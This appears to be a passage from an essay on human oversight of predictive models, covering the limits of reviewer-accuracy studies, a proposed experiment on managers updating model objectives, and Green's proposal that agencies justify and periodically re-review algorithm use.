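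These tests show very little about people who set objectives. Researchers can measure a reviewer's accuracy because they know the right answer, such as the correct diagnosis. When the head of subscriptions decides how much a subscriber is worth to the company in a bad year, there is no known right answer to check her decision against. She also makes such decisions rarely, so even a large company would supply only a few cases to study. Vaccaro and colleagues' results don't show that software should choose the objective, because the researchers had already chosen the task and the way to score it. The results from Allegheny County give slightly more support to human control, because managers, like the hotline staff, often have information that the model lacks, such as the state of the company's finances. But a manager who knows about a cash shortage may still forget that a model uses the old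 costs.

Researchers could test that last step by recruiting several hundred managers, giving each of them a company's plans and a short description of its models, and then announcing a change of priorities. A randomly chosen group would also get a statement of each model's purpose of the kind that SR 26-2 recommends, with a named owner and a review date. The researchers could count how many managers in each group asked for the right model to be changed. Like the harder benchmark for agents, the experiment would need priorities settled in advance, so it could not measure whether managers set good ones.

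Instead of relying on reviewers, Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the case. This would force someone to state and defend the objective before the first prediction. A single review at the start would not catch an objective that later went out of date, so the agency would have to repeat the review whenever its priorities changed, and someone would have to be responsible for noticing those changes.
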